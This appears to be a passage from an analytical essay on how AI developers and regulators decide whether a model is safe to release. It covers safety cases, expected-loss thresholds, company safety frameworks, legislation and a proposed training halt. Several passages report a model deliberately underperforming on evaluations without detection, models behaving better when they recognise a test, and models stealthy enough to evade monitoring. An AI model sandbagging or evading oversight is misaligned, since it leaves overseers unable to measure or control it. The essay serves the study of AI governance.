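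One remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. For example, the 30,000 trials that the agent passed may all have been short, or the agent may have permission to delete the backups that worked. For each defeater, the company must find evidence against it, change the system, or leave it in the case as a known doubt. Before Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview, somebody could have written down the defeater that the simulated sessions were unlike the long ones in real use.

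A search can also turn up evidence in the system's favour. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how testers would judge them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although many people would expect the opposite. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could cite this as a reason to trust a test's ranking of models on similar behaviour, but not the exact rates it measures.

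The other common remedy is independent review. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI hopes the assessors will uncover failures it might not have anticipated. Transluce's job is the closest to reviewing a safety case. It will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, using safety case documents that OpenAI will provide.

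The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that Transluce has only six weeks and cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Apollo's terms are somewhat better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

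Access matters so much because many defeaters are facts about how a company works that do not appear in its argument. An outsider who reads only the coding agent's safety case can check the multiplication and ask whether the two failures are independent. But the outsider would have to talk to the engineers or look at the system to find out that one of them, in a hurry, gave the agent the password to the backups.

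## Where would each view set the bar for release?

A safety case explains why a developer thinks a release is acceptable. Before anyone can judge the case, the developer or a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept and what evidence to demand. People who rely on testing, people who want a theory first, and people who treat tests as one part of an argument would each write a different rule.

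### Turning the positions into rules

Under a testing-first rule, the company would set limits before it tested the coding agent, such as a maximum rate of exceeding permissions and a maximum score on hacking exercises. If the agent stayed within them, the company would release it to a few customers, then to more as long as nothing went seriously wrong. It would also decide in advance which incidents would make it withdraw the agent. This works only if the company can withdraw the agent, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's parameters for anyone to download. Such a developer also can't expand access in stages.

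A theory-first rule would forbid release above a stated level of capability until researchers could predict how the system would behave in situations nobody had tested. Stricter versions would forbid training as well. The coding agent would probably fall below the level, but the company would have to show this with capability evaluations, so even this rule depends on tests. A model above the level could appear to be below it by deliberately doing badly on them. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations without getting caught, the model succeeded.

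Under a mixed rule, the evidence a company needs would depend on the harm its system could do. Clean test results would be enough for an agent whose worst mistake takes ten minutes to reverse. As the possible harm became greater and harder to undo, the company would also need safeguards or evidence such as strict limits on what the agent can reach, or an account of how it generalises that had already made correct predictions. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic recommends that governments adopt a similar "regulatory ladder". Today's models would need transparency and basic oversight, while the most capable future ones might need rules more like those for nuclear energy or finance.

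The mixed rule is vague until somebody says how much harm calls for how much evidence. A simple calculation can make it more definite.

### The expected-loss test

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails badly, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of using it. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, and the test is to release only if

*p* × *L* < *B*.

The highest acceptable failure probability is therefore *B*/*L*. By the rule of three, *n* independent trials without a failure put *p* below about 3/*n*. Clean trials alone can show that a system passes only if 3/*n* is less than *B*/*L*, which means that

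*n* > 3*L*/*B*.

The table applies the test to three systems, with invented figures.

| System | Benefit | Loss if it fails | Highest acceptable probability | What clean tests must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | $3 per conversation | $200 | 1.5% per conversation | More than 200 trials |
| Coding agent with network access | $20 per job | $2 million | 1 in 100,000 per job | More than 300,000 trials |
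| System that could kill everyone | 10 million lives saved | 8 billion lives | 1 in 800 for the whole release | Sensitivity of nearly 99%, if the prior is 10% |

For the customer-service assistant, a bad failure might be promising a refund that the shop does not owe. The shop can test for this in an afternoon, and the assistant does not need a perfect record. If it made five such mistakes in 1,000 trial conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.05 per cent. The expected loss would then be at most $2.10 per conversation, less than the $3 benefit.

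Suppose the coding agent has completed 30,000 independent trial jobs without a bad failure, such as breaking into another company's systems. Its failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, which would mean an expected loss of $200 per job, ten times the benefit. The rate could also be zero, in which case the company should release the agent at once. There are too few trials to distinguish between these possibilities.

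The company could run another 270,000 or so trials, but it might do better to reduce the loss from the worst failure. If letting the agent connect only to approved addresses cut that loss to $100,000, the company would need only 15,000 clean trials, or 20,000 if the restriction also lowered the value of each job to $15. The 30,000 it already has would be enough in either case, provided the trials resemble customers' jobs and the agent does not behave better when it recognises a test.

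More trials help much less with the third system. Suppose it would speed up medical research enough to save 10 million lives, but would kill all 8 billion people if it were misaligned. Whether it is misaligned is a single fact about the system, so a thousand clean runs are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The sensitivity of the tests matters more. With a 10 per cent prior probability of misalignment, they would have to catch nearly 99 per cent of misaligned systems to bring the risk below one in 800, the point at which expected deaths equal lives saved.

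Even if the tests were as sensitive as the best result in AuditBench, a clean result would leave a 1.5 per cent chance of misalignment, which means about 117 million expected deaths, compared with 10 million lives saved. Somebody who began with a one in 10,000 prior for misalignment would expect only 800,000 deaths and would release the system without testing it. Both people would be using the same formula and test results, but they disagree about what training tends to produce. Resolving that disagreement would take a theory of alignment or far more sensitive tests than anyone has.

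This suggests a practical version of the mixed rule. A developer can rely on testing if it can run enough trials to get below *B*/*L* and has good reason to think the trials are representative. Otherwise, it has to reduce the possible loss or find another kind of evidence.

### What expected loss leaves out

The calculation adds up all gains and losses without considering who gains and who loses. When the coding agent does its job well, the company and its customer share the $20. When it breaks into a third company's systems, that company loses $2 million, although it never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the agent. The release might pass the test and still be unfair. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, makes a broader version of this complaint, calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025,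 *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

Making developers pay for the damage their models do can correct some of this, because they would then count other people's losses as their own. Courts may push them in that direction. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect compensation for human extinction.

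An average failure rate also doesn't show when failures happen. An agent that does a million jobs a day and fails at one in 100,000 will fail about ten times a day, and its customers can prepare for that. If a year's worth of failures came in one morning, the year's average would be the same, but the damage might be too great for the company to repair or its insurer to cover.

### The companies' thresholds

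No large developer publishes a rule in the form *p* × *L* < *B*. Most set capability levels and specify the protections a model needs at each one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. Nine policies had conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The nine elements METR looked for did not include an ability to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

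OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, such as by enabling an expert to develop a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

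In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the higher level for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company was monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that this took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the use being monitored.

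On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) consists mostly of test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in 12 still got past the model, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers, monitoring, and limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

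This was a testing-first decision with several layers of control. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gave no figure for the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that the sections on safeguards include almost nothing about the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism still applies, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI took the steps it promised but cannot work out how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to refuse to release it.

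The framework also lists claims that OpenAI could use to argue that a model will not do harm on its own. One is that the model consistently applies human values in novel settings. That is a prediction about untested situations. A theory of alignment would provide such predictions, but OpenAI does not ask for one to support this claim.

Competition can lower these bars. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI previously said it would not release any model with more than a medium risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements under its current framework if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer could determine how far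 other developers lower their standards.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the protections required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not provide them. Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, with provision for outside review.

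According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In its defence, Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. Expected loss also counts against pausing alone. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses gives up all of its own benefit but removes only part of the danger. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause.

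The new policy is closer to the mixed rule in one respect, because it requires Anthropic to argue in a risk report that the risk is acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic thought its alignment assessments and monitoring were enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, though not negligible. It also planned to validate its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, which would give some evidence of how sensitive those methods are. But the policy no longer includes a firm promise about what happens if the argument fails.

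Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels. Version 3.0 has separate sets for misuse, machine-learning research by AI, and misalignment. Google DeepMind defines its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as quoted by METR, by the additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is unusual and very close to *p* × *L*. The company also requires an internal review of a safety case before generally releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, so a good test score on its own is not enough.

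### What the law asks for

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must test the model and explain in writing why its risks are acceptable. In most cases, the Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

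OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Code and California's SB 53, shows how a developer might do this. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and lists foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasoning. For the coding agent, one such condition might be that customers start giving it permission to delete their backups. Having to list these conditions makes a company think about the assumptions behind its tests, even though nobody requires it to have a theory of alignment.

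That approach would not supply enough evidence at the same document's highest tier for loss of control. The tier, which OpenAI still describes as exploratory, covers models so stealthy that monitoring them and their written reasoning cannot reliably rule out that they are evading human control. A developer could hardly justify releasing such a model because its monitors had found nothing.

SB 53 is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state does not set the thresholds. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they need not hire an auditor to approve a release. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

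The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This resembles the mixed rule, since whether a risk is unreasonable presumably depends on how great the harm could be, but courts would have had to decide what evidence was enough. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December is closer to California's law and mainly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents promptly.

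None of these laws requires a developer to have a theory of how its model will generalise. The EU's Code comes closest to the mixed rule, because it calls for reasons as well as test results. In the United States, some of the pressure for outside checks has come from a voluntary agreement. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its November 2026 contracts with four assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

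### Who has to prove what?

When tests leave a wide range of possible failure rates, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The coding agent's 30,000 clean trials are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about one in 10,000. If the company has to prove that the agent is safe, it must assume the highest rate in that range, and the resulting expected loss of $200 per job rules out release. If critics have to prove that the agent is dangerous, the company can assume a rate of zero and release the agent immediately.

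In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of putting the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. He was responding to OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment*, which attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had worked on that release, said OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. Nolan reports that he praised most of the post but thought this part treated concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

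OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 may have been sensible even though the model turned out to be harmless, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible in a year without a fire. How each side judges that caution matters because, if it was a mistake, similar caution about a later model may look like a mistake too.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, read OpenAI as saying that it would rely on testing in a secure environment rather than on mathematical proof of safety. He found it strange to give up proof, which he considered a useful tool. He also thought that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

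OpenAI's formal position is more cautious than the attitude Brundage described. Under its framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group should recommend deploying a High model only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI adds in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It did so again with Astra. The company therefore has to satisfy itself that a release is safe if the model is at the High level or above. Below that level, the burden is closer to what Brundage feared, because a model needs none of these special safeguards unless somebody has reason to think it dangerous.

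Someone must also decide whether the burden of proof has been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it. All three are part of the organisation that profits from the release. This hardly matters for a customer-service assistant, because the shop using it will soon notice if it performs badly. Letting the developer judge its own case is much harder to defend when the people at risk are outsiders who cannot refuse the risk.

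### A halt until there is a theory

MIRI would place the burden of proof on developers, and does not think anyone can currently meet it for superintelligence. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Governments would gather large collections of AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that could make training much more efficient.

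A limit on computing power is more practical than a limit on capability, because inspectors can apply it before a model exists and a model can't evade it by deliberately underperforming on tests. But it would also forbid large models that are harmless, and better training methods might eventually produce dangerous models within the limit, which is why the draft covers research too.

One objection to a halt is that nobody has agreed how to tell when a theory is good enough to end it. A regulator could turn Soares's description of a mature science into a test by asking rival teams to publish predictions about unfamiliar models and seeing whose came true. But those models would all be below the limit, and success with them might not carry over to a superintelligence, as Soares's own example of Newton's mechanics shows. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that not knowing what would make superintelligence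 safe is hardly a reason to build it. But a ban with no agreed way to end it would be hard to maintain for decades, and governments under pressure might accept a weak theory as an excuse to lift it.

Rivals might not wait, either, so a company that halted alone would probably just fall behind, as Anthropic evidently feared when it changed its policy. MIRI accepts this, which is why it wants an international agreement with inspections rather than a promise from one developer. The proposal depends on rival governments agreeing to it and being able to detect cheating. Otherwise, the most careful developers might stop while less careful ones built the same systems with less testing.

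A halt would also mean giving up some defences. While OpenAI was testing Astra's hacking ability, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws that criminals could have found first. OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI wants defenders to have such models before attackers do, so it offers its most advanced hacking tools to selected users. MIRI's supporters can answer that people would need fewer defences against powerful AI if nobody built it. That is true of future models, but human attackers and the models they already have would remain. A halt that left existing models in use would give up fewer defences, though it would still rule out better models.

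The expected-loss test can include the harm caused by waiting. Suppose that delaying the medical system by two years would result in 2 million deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 4,000. To anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, that is a very small reduction to expect from two years of research. But whether a halt would help depends on what the research requires. If researchers can learn what they need from the models they already have, a halt would give them time to do it. If a theory can come only from experiments on more capable models, as some supporters of testing believe, a halt would also delay the theory.
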